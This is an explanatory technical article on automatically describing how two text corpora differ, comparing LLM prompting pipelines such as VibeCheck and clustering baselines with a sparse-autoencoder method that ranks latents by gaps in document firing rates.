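# Explaining how two text corpora differ with sparse autoencoder features

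## What does it mean to explain how two bodies of text differ?

A corpus is a collection of documents, and a document can be any single piece of text, such as a review, a speech, or a chatbot's reply. A political scientist may compare two corpora to learn how two parties talk about the same law, and a developer may do so to learn how a new chatbot's answers differ from the old one's. If each corpus has only twenty documents, the obvious method is to read them all. When each has twenty thousand, people turn to software, hoping to get a short list of plain sentences that each describe something more common in one corpus than in the other.

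There are two main ways to use a language model to explain how two corpora differ. One is to prompt the model with texts from both and ask for the differences. The other is to run the texts through the model and examine its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents this activity using a few entries from a very large dictionary.

Film descriptions with genre labels make a good test case because the right answer is known in advance. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the descriptions in each genre with 500 random ones from outside it, aiming to recover the genre from the texts alone. For action films, the SAE feature with the biggest gap between the two sets had the description "Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations", which matches the genre closely. For romance, the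 description was "Will they/won't they writing tropes", which is related to the genre but narrower. For musicals, it was about constructing a creative scenario, and few readers would guess "musical" from that. A language model graded the three descriptions against the true genres and gave them 1, 0.5 and 0.

The action answer is useful partly because it names a property that a person can judge present or absent in a single description. The property only has to hold more often for action films than for other films, so there can be exceptions in both groups.

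### The task, stated formally

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, turned this into a precise problem. Call the two corpora D₀ and D₁, and let s be a short description such as "is military-related". For a document x₁ from D₁ and a document x₀ from D₀, define h_s(x₁, x₀) as 1 if people consider x₁ "more s" than x₀, and as 0 otherwise. The score of s is its classification accuracy, the average over random pairs:

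CA(s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)]

A good s usually lets someone tell which of two documents, one from each corpus, came from D₁. The task is to find the s with the highest score.

A year later Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, used a version that looks at one document at a time. Their running example is a doctor with two piles of patient reports, one for drug A and one for drug B, and the hypothesis that the first pile more often "mentions feelings of paranoia". Let T(h, x), a number between 0 and 1, be the certainty that hypothesis h is true of document x. The validity of h is then

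V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over corpus A) − (average of T(h, x) over corpus B)

If the property is a plain yes or no and a tied pair counts as half, CA equals ½ + V/2. For example, if 60% of action descriptions contain a dramatic confrontation and 20% of the others do (made-up figures), V is 0.4 and CA is 0.7. V is easier to read, and Jiang and colleagues also report their differences as a gap between two percentages.

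A hypothesis with a high V isn't necessarily useful. If a teacher compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about style, the hypothesis "achieves higher scores" is valid by definition but doesn't describe style. V also depends on the reader. Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people from different social backgrounds disagree about what "this sentence is offensive" means.

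### Proposing and checking

Explaining how two corpora differ involves proposing a hypothesis and checking whether it holds. Proposing one is hard because there are endless possible sentences and no obvious way to improve a poor one in small steps. Checking is simple in principle but tedious, since it requires sampling documents from each corpus and deciding whether the hypothesis is true of each one. People are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive, so a language model, called the judge, usually does the checking instead. The verified difference is the gap between the two corpora in how often the judge labels the hypothesis true.

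The SAE method and the prompting method differ in how they propose sentences describing the differences, but the same judge can check the sentences from either, which makes a fair comparison possible. With a strict check, the proposer can be wrong quite often, since a bad guess takes one round of checking and is then dropped. The check should use documents that the proposer hasn't seen, or a difference that appears by chance in a small sample will pass when tested on that same sample. Zhong and colleagues set aside half of each corpus for this purpose in 2023.

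A good explanation of how two bodies of text differ can correct what people believe about their own data. Researchers had long used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues described the "objective" class with "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class with "is a quote from a film review". The team checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had indeed collected 5,000 sentences from film plot summaries and 5,000 from film reviews. Several recent papers had used SUBJ without noticing this.

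### What word counts and distances leave out

Counting words takes far less work than any of this, and it does find differences. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tried several ways of doing it on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. One was to take each word's share of all Democratic words and subtract its share of all Republican words. This showed that Republicans talked more about babies and Democrats more about women. But "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one, because the shares of very common words vary most from sample to sample. The usual remedy is to delete function words beforehand, but that would also delete "her", which almost certainly carries political meaning in a debate about abortion.

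Monroe and colleagues propose better statistics that help with this sort of noise. Another improvement is to measure the share of documents that contain a word, instead of the word's share of all words, so that a document repeating a word fifty times counts only once. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compares human and ChatGPT-edited text this way.

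Word counts ignore context, and statistical analysis can't correct for this. "Killer" counts the same in "the police hunt the killer" and "the soundtrack is killer". Some properties also have no characteristic word. For example, a chatbot can clarify an ambiguous question in many different wordings.

Embeddings take account of context. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. MAUVE, a popular score for how far apart two corpora are, computes one embedding per text, sorts the texts of both corpora into clusters, and compares how often each corpus lands in each cluster. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) show in *SOL* that the score changes with the number of texts and clusters, and that a standard version of it fails to detect random words inserted near the start of a text. Their measure keeps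 a separate list of numbers for every word or word piece and does better on both problems.

Still, the output is one number. That is enough for ranking text generators, which is how Kornhardt and colleagues want to use it, but it doesn't show how two corpora differ. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) make a more general complaint in *What is different between these datasets?* that many techniques detect that two datasets differ, but few explain the difference in a way that people can use. A participant in the interviews behind *Beyond One Output* (2026) raised a related problem. Asked for stories about a boy and his pet, a language model might give many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. "Is that similar?" the participant wondered. A single distance can't show that the stories differ in plot but share the same names.

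The ideal unit of comparison would be as sensitive to context as an embedding and as easy to count and name as a word. SAE features are an attempt to get close to this ideal.

### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation x. The activation depends on both the token and the text before it, so the two uses of "killer" get different activations.

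The individual numbers in x rarely mean anything on their own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at once.

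An SAE tries to recover those features. It has an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple function σ, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result, a, is a longer vector than x. Its entries are the latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents, and x̂ is its attempt. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets so as to minimise a loss, which in the form given in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is

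L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, a constant λ times the total size of the latents, pushes most of them to zero on any given token. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative that drops this penalty and keeps only the K largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

An SAE has more latents than x has dimensions, but it can use only a few of them on each token. Without this limit, it could copy x perfectly in endlessly many arbitrary ways, and no latent would have to stand for anything. Peng and colleagues give the intuition that all the text on the internet covers an enormous range of concepts, while one sentence touches very few. A large set of latents, with only a few active on each token, matches that pattern. The loss has no term that requires latents to be meaningful, but researchers who examined them found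 that they often line up with a single concept.

In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Jiang and colleagues use an SAE from the company Goodfire that works on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The SAE has 65,536 latents, of which about 121 are active on an average token.

### A latent as a yes/no question

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy latent, number 42, which is active on text about dogs. Row 42 of W_enc defines a direction in activation space, and the latent is zero unless x points far enough in that direction. On the film description "A lonely widower adopts a stray terrier", latent 42 might be zero until the last word, where it rises to 3.1. On a description of a bank robbery, it would be zero throughout. Each document therefore gets a yes or no for whether latent 42 was active on any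 of its tokens.

We need a label to know what a latent detects. To get one, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases on which the latent is active and ten on which it isn't, and ask what the first ten have in common. The label might be "mentions of dogs". This has to be done only once per SAE, and the labels can then be used for any corpus.

A latent's firing rate in a corpus is the share of documents in which it is active, and its firing-rate gap is the difference between its rates in two corpora. The gap has the same formula as V(h), with the latent's activity in place of T(h, x). The firing rate is also the document count from the word-counting literature, with latents in place of words. The SAE method computes tens of thousands of gaps at once and starts from the largest, so proposing a hypothesis no longer requires searching through all possible sentences. A language model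 then turns the chosen latents into sentences.

Comparing corpora is a different use of SAEs from the ones that gave them a poor reputation. Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which SAEs lost to simple baselines at detecting a concept the researcher had named beforehand. They find this unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction of an activation holds less information than the activation itself. A researcher who already wants to know about dogs, for example, can ask the judge directly. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows yet what to ask, which is the normal situation when comparing two corpora.

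A gap in firing rates still needs to be verified as a difference between the corpora. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a latent's description as a hypothesis that needs testing on new examples. They also warn that a concept may be present in a text even when its latent is inactive, because a more specialised latent can fire instead. For example, a "terrier" latent might be active where one expected the "dog" latent. Verifying a difference therefore requires a judge that reads the documents themselves.

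### Why the reader need not be the author

Most SAE research studies a language model, and the SAE has to come from that same model. When researchers study text instead, the SAE can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text, because any model can process any text. Jiang and colleagues call the model that processes the text the "reader" model. They used a Llama reader on film descriptions and on answers from Grok-4, GPT-5 and other chatbots, without needing those chatbots' internal activations.

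Using a single reader for both corpora is better than having each model read its own output. Latent 42 in one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 42 in another, so firing rates from two different SAEs have no common scale. A single reader with one SAE measures both corpora on the same set of features, but that set is limited to what the reader represents and the SAE learned. The Goodfire SAE was trained on chatbot conversations, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data shapes which hypotheses can come up.

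Whether this beats asking a language model for the differences depends on whether one measures accuracy, cost or subtlety. Accuracy, the most obvious measure, is whether a method recovers a difference known in advance, such as a genre, or, when no answer is known, how large a difference the judge confirms. Cost depends mostly on how many tokens the models must process, including those used to write labels. Subtlety is harder to define. It concerns properties that a reader would overlook because they are rare or because a more obvious property obscures them. For example, a method could report correctly and at low cost that one set of stories is sadder than another, but miss that every dog in the sadder set is called Fido.

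## How does a language model find the differences when it is asked to?

The most direct method is to paste both corpora into one prompt and ask how they differ. This can work with small corpora and a recent model. As a baseline in their genre test, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both sets of film descriptions and asked for one sentence about the biggest difference. Larger corpora don't fit in one prompt. In 2022 GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words, and the corpora that Zhong and colleagues collected in 2023 average about 17,000 documents each. A prompting method for larger corpora therefore has to specify which documents the model reads and how to combine many partial answers.

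### Guessing from a few documents, checking on many

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues split the work between two models, a proposer (GPT-3) and a verifier. They gave GPT-3 five documents from each corpus and had it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second describes a whole group, so nobody can check it on a single document. The team therefore blocked the word "group" and cut off every completion at the first comma or full stop.

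To pick informative documents, they also trained a classifier to tell the two corpora apart. They built ten prompts from the 5% of documents it classified most confidently, ten from the top 20%, and ten from all documents. With two completions per prompt, this gave 60 hypotheses.

The verifier, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, then read 400 random pairs of documents, one from each corpus. For each pair it answered questions such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The system returned the five hypotheses with the highest estimated classification accuracy.

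The test used 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what sets one class apart. A dataset counts as solved in the table if at least one of the five hypotheses meant the same or nearly the same as a human description. Fine-tuning here means extra training on 302 example hypotheses, each with sentences that fit it and sentences that don't.

| System | Datasets solved (of 54) | Share |
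|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 4 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3 with verifier | 17 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with verifier | 33 | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3, fine-tuned, with verifier | 41 | 76% |

The increase from 4 to 17 came from checking alone. Both rows used the same weak model as the proposer, so it must have been producing good hypotheses that couldn't be told apart from the bad ones without checking.

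However, checking can't recover a difference that the proposer never suggests, and five documents show little of a corpus. Suppose 2% of the documents in one corpus have some property and none in the other do. A random sample of five from the first corpus includes at least one document with the property with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Over thirty prompts, the property would appear in about three, each time in a single document, so no prompt would show it as a pattern.

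Longer context windows have eased this limit but not removed it. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the same design to images. A proposer reads 20 images from each set per round, and a ranker scores the hypotheses on the full sets. The stated reason is that comparing large datasets directly is still not feasible for models that read images.

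### Telling the model what one wants to know

Any two large corpora differ in many ways, and most of the differences don't interest the person asking. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system therefore added a goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, along with a description of where the corpora came from. The proposer model received a few random documents from each corpus and wrote a list of hypotheses. The system repeated this with different documents until it had 60 hypotheses. A second model, Flan-T5, then assessed whether each hypothesis was true of individual documents, and the system dropped any hypothesis whose gap between the corpora had a p-value above 0.001.

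To see whether the goal helped, the team generated 300 pairs of corpora that differed in two ways. For example, corpus A might be entirely in English and corpus B entirely in French, while 60% to 100% of A was about sports and the same share of B was about art. If the goal was to find differences in topic, "is sports-related" was correct and "is in English" was wrong, even though language was the more obvious difference. GPT-4 got 27% right with both the goal and the validator, 15% without the goal, 8% without the validator and 5% with neither. These scores are low for such large differences, but the scoring was strict. The team counted only one hypothesis per problem, and it had to be equivalent to the right answer.

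Three of the researchers rated an older GPT-3 model's proposals for 100 real problems without knowing which prompts had stated the goal. They judged 79% of the proposals directly relevant when the prompt stated the goal and 52% when it didn't.

For all five findings that the paper discusses in detail, the automatic check with Flan-T5 gave a larger gap between the corpora than human raters found in documents the system hadn't seen. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, with a gap of 0.38 according to Flan-T5 and 0.16 according to the human raters. Some of this difference probably comes from selection, since Flan-T5 measured the gaps on the same half of the data that was used to generate the hypotheses.

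The system also produced redundant findings. From one set of airline reviews, it reported complaints about rude, unprofessional staff and, separately, complaints about rude, unhelpful staff. Both may be true, but ten findings that overlap this much contain perhaps three distinct ones.

### Comparing replies to the same prompt

When the corpora are replies from two chatbots, the most visible differences between random samples may be in topic. One sample might contain a recipe and tax advice, and the other a poem and a bug fix. Giving both chatbots the same prompts and comparing their replies in pairs removes most of this noise.

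*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs of replies from two models to find "vibes", which are axes with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads 20 pairs in batches of five and lists the axes on which the replies differ. A further step condenses these lists to the most common axes. Two judge models then score new pairs on each axis, giving 1 if model A's reply is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. The system discards an axis if the judges barely agree or if the scores hardly separate the two models.

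It then trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores which model wrote which reply. It gives GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier gets wrong and asks for axes that aren't on the list yet. GPT-4o can read only a limited number of pairs, and these are more useful than more random samples because the known differences fail to explain them. Dunlap and colleagues found that new axes stopped helping much after three to five rounds.

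On real user conversations with Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the resulting axes predicted the model with 80% accuracy and the user's preferred reply with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama scored as friendlier, funnier and more likely to say controversial things.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with human observations. An earlier study, in which 200 annotators read answers by ChatGPT and by humans to the same questions, had produced ten observations about how the answers differ. VibeCheck recovered most of them but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question where people digress. The team suspects that the proposer, a GPT model, missed these because GPT models have both weaknesses themselves. Three of VibeCheck's top ten axes (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive) matched the same human observation, so the repetition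 problem of 2023 remained.

### Condensing thousands of differences into ten

VibeCheck's proposer reads only 20 pairs per round, while the two baselines that Jiang and colleagues built from it, LLM-S and LLM-C, read every pair. Both start by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash one prompt at a time, along with the replies of the target model and the model it is compared with. In the larger comparisons, Gemini gets the replies of nine other models and has to name properties that only the target's reply has. It lists the differences, giving each a category, a short description and an impact rating.

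If each prompt yields five differences (a made-up figure), 1,000 prompts yield 5,000, but the final list can have at most ten. The baselines differ in how they reduce the differences to this final list.

LLM-S summarises the differences from 100 prompts at a time. It asks Gemini for the main patterns in each batch, with one or two examples of each and a rough frequency, which Gemini estimates rather than counts. Another call turns the batch summaries into at most ten hypotheses. A difference that occurs in one reply out of a hundred is unlikely to appear in any batch summary, and the last call cannot recover a difference that the summaries omit.

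LLM-C computes an embedding of each description and groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of clusters, here ten, each around a central point. Gemini then reads the five descriptions closest to each centre and writes one sentence for the whole cluster.

K-means assigns every difference to a cluster, so unrelated findings can end up together. When Jiang and colleagues compared the chatbot LLaVA with Vicuna, the model it was built from, one LLM-C hypothesis described a reply as either more complete and runnable or much less helpful and more incomplete. This hypothesis combines two opposite findings, so it fits almost any reply. K-means also split one finding across two clusters in a comparison of coding answers written with and without an extra system prompt. Both clusters got a label about explaining the algorithm step by step before showing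 code.

In comparisons with many models, the SAE method's hypotheses held up more often than the baselines', which Jiang and colleagues attribute to this compression. They argue that it is hard to describe a difference concisely without losing what is distinctive about it. They may be right, but they chose to use ten clusters, and a different clustering method might not have the same problem.

### A stronger clustering pipeline

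Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, kept the general plan of LLM-C and changed most of the parts. Their pipeline runs on two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both replies and lists the differences, noting for each one which model shows more of the property.
2. A script replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in every description with the same placeholder and stores the original names separately.
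3. An embedding model converts each description into a vector. Two standard techniques for compressing data, PCA and UMAP, shrink the vector to 128 numbers and then to 30, and an algorithm called HDBSCAN finds the clusters.
4. Gemini writes one short, testable hypothesis for each cluster.
5. The script looks up the stored names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's differences point to. If that model has less than 65% of them, the script drops the cluster.

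Hiding the model names can keep a near-even split from looking like a real difference. Suppose Gemini notes 300 differences in length, and model A is the wordier one in 160 of them, or 53%. If the names stayed in, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" could land in separate clusters, and the cluster of 160 would look like solid evidence about model A. With the names hidden, all 300 can fall into one cluster, which the 65% rule removes.

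HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can leave isolated points out, so it is less likely to force unrelated points together and can produce a longer list. When Kempf and colleagues ran the SAE method for comparison, they had it write 40 hypotheses instead of ten to match their own pipeline's output.

The new steps lose information too. A difference that Gemini notes in only two or three pairs will rarely form a dense region, so HDBSCAN treats it as noise. The 65% rule also can't distinguish random variation from a difference that depends on context. If model A writes longer answers about code and shorter ones about everything else, the cluster on length may split evenly and be dropped, although both differences are real.

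Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, use the term sign reversal for a difference that changes direction between subgroups of the texts. They built corpora of summaries of US bills in which the topics typical of corpus A before 2011 were typical of corpus B afterwards. Prompting a model with sampled texts recovered few of these differences, and labelling each text with its period didn't reliably help. Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, because the gap in a latent's firing rate between the corpora cancels out when the direction flips.

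### The order of the texts

A language model's answer can depend on which text comes first. A judge that tends to favour the first reply will confirm false differences if model A's reply always comes first. Prompting methods have dealt with this bias in several ways.

Zhong and colleagues ran their verifier on each pair in both orders. With V equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score of hypothesis s on a pair was

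½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

A verifier that answers "yes" both times gives ½, a tie. VibeCheck similarly records a tie for any judge whose verdict changes with the order. Kempf and colleagues swap the two replies at random half the time and ask once. This halves the number of queries, and a judge biased towards one position then adds noise without favouring either model. Individual verdicts can still be wrong, and the method doesn't identify which ones.

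These remedies protect the checking step, but the order of texts can also affect what a model proposes, which is harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues showed this on a related task, in which a model looks for traits that unexpectedly occur together within one corpus. They added a few generated texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to a corpus of about 1,000 texts and asked a model to list surprising correlations. Then they shuffled the corpus and asked again, ten times in all. The model found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its output. Any method that puts hundreds of documents into one prompt probably has the same weakness, and a user who runs it only once won't notice.

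### Designs from later in 2026 and beyond fixed prompts

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, cluster the prompts before looking for differences, so that findings from different topics are not merged. For each cluster, a model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes one hypothesis. A judge then scores unseen replies from 0 to 100 without knowing which model wrote them. The team keeps a hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models after a correction for testing many hypotheses, which aims to limit false findings to 5% of those kept. The team also objects that VibeCheck has no comparable statistical safeguard.

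In their main test, they gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy. They tested 36 personas, with four runs each. In every run, the persona appeared in at least one hypothesis from an unrelated prompt cluster, and on average it appeared in the hypotheses from 65% of those clusters. A persona affects nearly every reply, so it is fairly easy to detect. Each cluster yields only one hypothesis, so a second, subtler difference on the same topic goes unreported.

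The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* writes its own prompts, whereas the methods above compare texts they are given. It sends each prompt to both models, reads up to five replies from each, forms a hypothesis and tries to disprove it with further prompts, for at most ten turns. It is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and it may report that it found no difference. In one run, it found that Gemini 3 Flash, when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, wrote only male heroes and kept naming them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the heroes' genders and names. A fixed set of prompts would reveal this only if it included several requests of that kind. The approach needs live access to both models, so it cannot be used on corpora such as Senate speeches or film descriptions.

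Most corpora can't meet the requirement for pairs either. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a write-up of a short exploratory project, describes a method that doesn't need them and compares it to a "black box SAE". A model reads one piece of a chat transcript at a time and lists 10 to 20 notable features, such as "uses emojis" or "backtracks in reasoning". The method then clusters the embeddings of these features, and a model names each cluster from 100 random members. The project didn't compare two corpora, but one could count how many documents in each have a given feature and subtract, as with latents.

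The likeness has limits. The model lists features without access to the other corpus, so it may leave out a habit that looks ordinary but is absent from the other corpus. It also picks out only 20 or 30 features per conversation, whereas an SAE gives thousands.

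## How do latents become a written description of the difference?

The SAE method finds the largest differences by counting, so a language model only has to describe those. Nick and Lily (2025) described a first version in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, posted on the forum LessWrong that August. They also led the paper by Jiang and colleagues, which came out in December 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

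### The procedure

For two corpora A and B, the paper's procedure has eight steps:

1. The reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and the SAE converts the activations from layer 50 into 65,536 latents per token.
2. For each latent, a script takes the highest activation on any token of the document.
3. The script records the latent as active in that document if this maximum is above zero, and as silent otherwise.
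4. It computes each latent's firing rate in A and in B and subtracts one from the other.
5. It keeps the 200 latents with the largest gaps, as long as the gap is above 0.03.
6. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new label for each of these latents, based on ten documents in which it is active and ten in which it is silent.
7. Gemini merges the labelled latents into at most ten hypotheses.
8. The judge reads the documents and checks each hypothesis.

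In symbols, let a_i(t) be the activation of latent i on token t. Steps 2 to 4 are then

v_i(d) = the largest a_i(t) over all tokens t in document d

f_i(A) = the share of documents d in A with v_i(d) > 0

g_i = f_i(A) − f_i(B)

With 1,000 documents in each corpus, a gap above 0.03 means the latent is active in over 30 more documents in one corpus than in the other. Step 5 doesn't test whether a gap this large could be due to chance.

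The paper gives two versions of the counting rule. The main text counts documents with more than one active token, and the appendix counts documents with at least one. The appendix version fits the rest of the procedure better, because the maximum in step 2 doesn't show how many tokens were active. Kempf and colleagues, who reran the method with some changes, also count every document whose maximum is above zero. The choice matters for properties that show up on a single token. Suppose a latent is active only on the exclamation mark in "Certainly!", and 300 of 1,000 replies contain this once (made-up numbers). Its firing rate is 30% under the appendix rule and zero under the main-text rule.

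All the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens because the Goodfire service that the team used to run the SAE had that limit. Goodfire has deprecated the service, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE itself is public, and the toolkit *InterpEmbed* runs it on the user's own hardware. The toolkit also saves the activations, so each corpus has to go through the reader only once.

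Jiang and colleagues found stored labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents. They suggest that the other 4,000 or so labels are missing because Goodfire removed harmful features, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Goodfire says it removed about 3.5% of this SAE's latents, or about 2,300, including ones that never activate. A difference in toxicity between two corpora may be harder to find with this SAE than other differences, since some of the latents that would show it are gone.

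### Putting the latents into words

Gemini labels a latent based on where the latent is active, so the script puts double angle brackets around every active token in the ten active documents. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider the words before the marked tokens, because the activation on a token depends on them too. For example, a latent for polite refusals might be active only on the comma after "I'm sorry", and a label based on that token alone would be "commas".

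The output is a short label and a one-sentence description of a document that has the property. For 200 latents with 20 documents each, Gemini processes 4,000 documents at this stage, including many repeats.

Merging is necessary because many latents overlap. Nick and Lily found 537 latents in this SAE with the same stored label, "Offensive request from the user". Goodfire noticed such duplicates in an earlier SAE for a smaller Llama model and called them "echo" features. That SAE's training penalised the total size of the latents, as in the loss given earlier. Two latents at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength, so the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates.

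In the merging step, Gemini gets each latent's description and firing-rate gap, along with one document where the latent fires and one where it doesn't. It also gets the user's question, which in the chatbot comparisons was "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" Each hypothesis must start with "This response" and be specific enough to check on a single reply. Gemini may write fewer than ten hypotheses if the remaining ones would overlap. It must also list the latents behind each hypothesis, so a user who doubts one can go back to the tokens that led to it.

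The August version filtered out latents with low-scoring labels before this step. The paper describes no such filter. Instead, the merging prompt includes a warning that some descriptions are inaccurate and an instruction for Gemini to ignore any latent whose description doesn't match its marked tokens.

Gemini merges similar latents only after the list is cut to 200, so latents for one difference could crowd out all the others. If one corpus contained far more offensive requests than the other, the 537 latents with that label could in principle take all 200 places, and Gemini would merge them into a single hypothesis. Merging similar latents before the cut would avoid this, but would require labelling or grouping many more of them.

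In the last step, the judge gets one hypothesis and one document at a time, without being told which corpus the document came from. It explains its reasoning in a few sentences, then answers yes or no, with instructions to answer no when unsure. Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if the verified difference is above one percentage point. Their judge reads the same documents that the latents came from, whereas Zhong and colleagues set aside half of each corpus for checking.

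### A worked example

Suppose someone sends 1,000 prompts to two chatbots, A and B, and gets two corpora of 1,000 replies. All numbers in this example are made up, and so are the latents, apart from one borrowed label. One of A's replies ends with "Let me know if you'd like more detail." Latent 101 has an activation of 1.2 on "know", 3.4 on "if" and zero on every other token. Its maximum is 3.4, so it counts as active in this reply. After all 2,000 replies, the counts for four of the latents are:

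| Latent | Stored label | Replies from A | Replies from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Polite closing phrases | 520 | 180 | 0.34 |
| 102 | Customer service language | 470 | 160 | 0.31 |
| 103 | Black holes | 90 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 104 | Ends of sentences | 996 | 994 | 0.002 |

Latent 104 is active in nearly every reply, but it is excluded because its gap is below 0.03. The other three get new labels. In the ten active replies for latent 101, the brackets surround offers of help in the last sentence, so Gemini writes "Offers of further help at the end of a reply". For latent 102, they surround phrases such as "feel free to ask", so the new label is "Invitations to ask follow-up questions".

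Latent 103 is active on "black coffee" and "black market", so its new label is "The word 'black'". Nick and Lily mention a real latent with the same fault in its label, which described it as being about black holes when it is simply active on the token "black".

Gemini then sees that latents 101 and 102 describe the same habit and merges them. It leaves out latent 103, since the user asked for significant differences. The finished hypothesis is:

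"This response ends by offering further help or inviting the user to ask for more."

As prompted, Gemini also estimates the size of the difference as the largest gap among the latents involved, which is 0.34. The judge then reads all 2,000 replies and finds the property in 610 from A and 230 from B, so the verified difference is 0.38.

The verified difference is larger than either gap here because each latent misses some cases. A reply that ends with "Want a shorter version?" might activate neither latent, but the judge would count it. Latent 101 might also wrongly activate on "I hope this helps", a polite ending without an offer.

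### Counting documents instead of measuring strength

The method reduces a latent's activations in a document to a yes or no. The first step is to take their maximum, which is known as max pooling. When a LessWrong reader asked why the team had chosen this over averaging, Nick and Lily answered that they cared more about the largest extent to which a property appears in a text than about its average presence. They hadn't investigated the alternatives thoroughly, and they added that another method would better distinguish a short text in which a property occurs once from a long text in which it occurs repeatedly.

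However, choosing the maximum or the average makes no difference to firing rates. A latent's activation is never negative, so its maximum, average and sum over a document are either all zero or all above zero, and all three give the same result for whether the latent fired. The choice matters for other uses of these numbers, such as searching a corpus, and it would matter for firing rates if the threshold were above zero.

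Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an offer of help activates a latent at 4.0 on only two tokens. The average is 0.4 in a reply of 20 tokens and 0.016 in a reply of 500, so averaging counts the offer only in the short reply. The maximum is 4.0 in both. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes a signal that appears on only a few tokens, while the maximum is more sensitive to outliers. It compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content, using a model's activations without an SAE. The maximum worked best for social and governance content, but the last token's activation alone did better for environmental content.

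In search, adding up the activations may be slightly better than either. *Latent Terms* (2026) tested this with SAE latents and found that max pooling did slightly but consistently worse, probably because the maximum ignores weaker repeated activations. Repetition usually suggests that a search result is relevant, but in a comparison of corpora, adding up activations would let one repetitive document outweigh many others, as with raw word counts.

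The more important choice is to ignore activation strength. An activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10, and a single stray token can be enough to count a latent as present in a document. Longer documents have more tokens on which this can happen, so a difference in length alone can produce a gap between the corpora.

Still, counting documents gives every latent a firing rate on the same scale, from 0 to 1. An activation of 3 may be strong for one latent and weak for another, so ranking by average strength would put latents with large values at the top whether or not they differ much between the corpora. Firing rates are also easy to compare with the judge's results, which are shares of documents.

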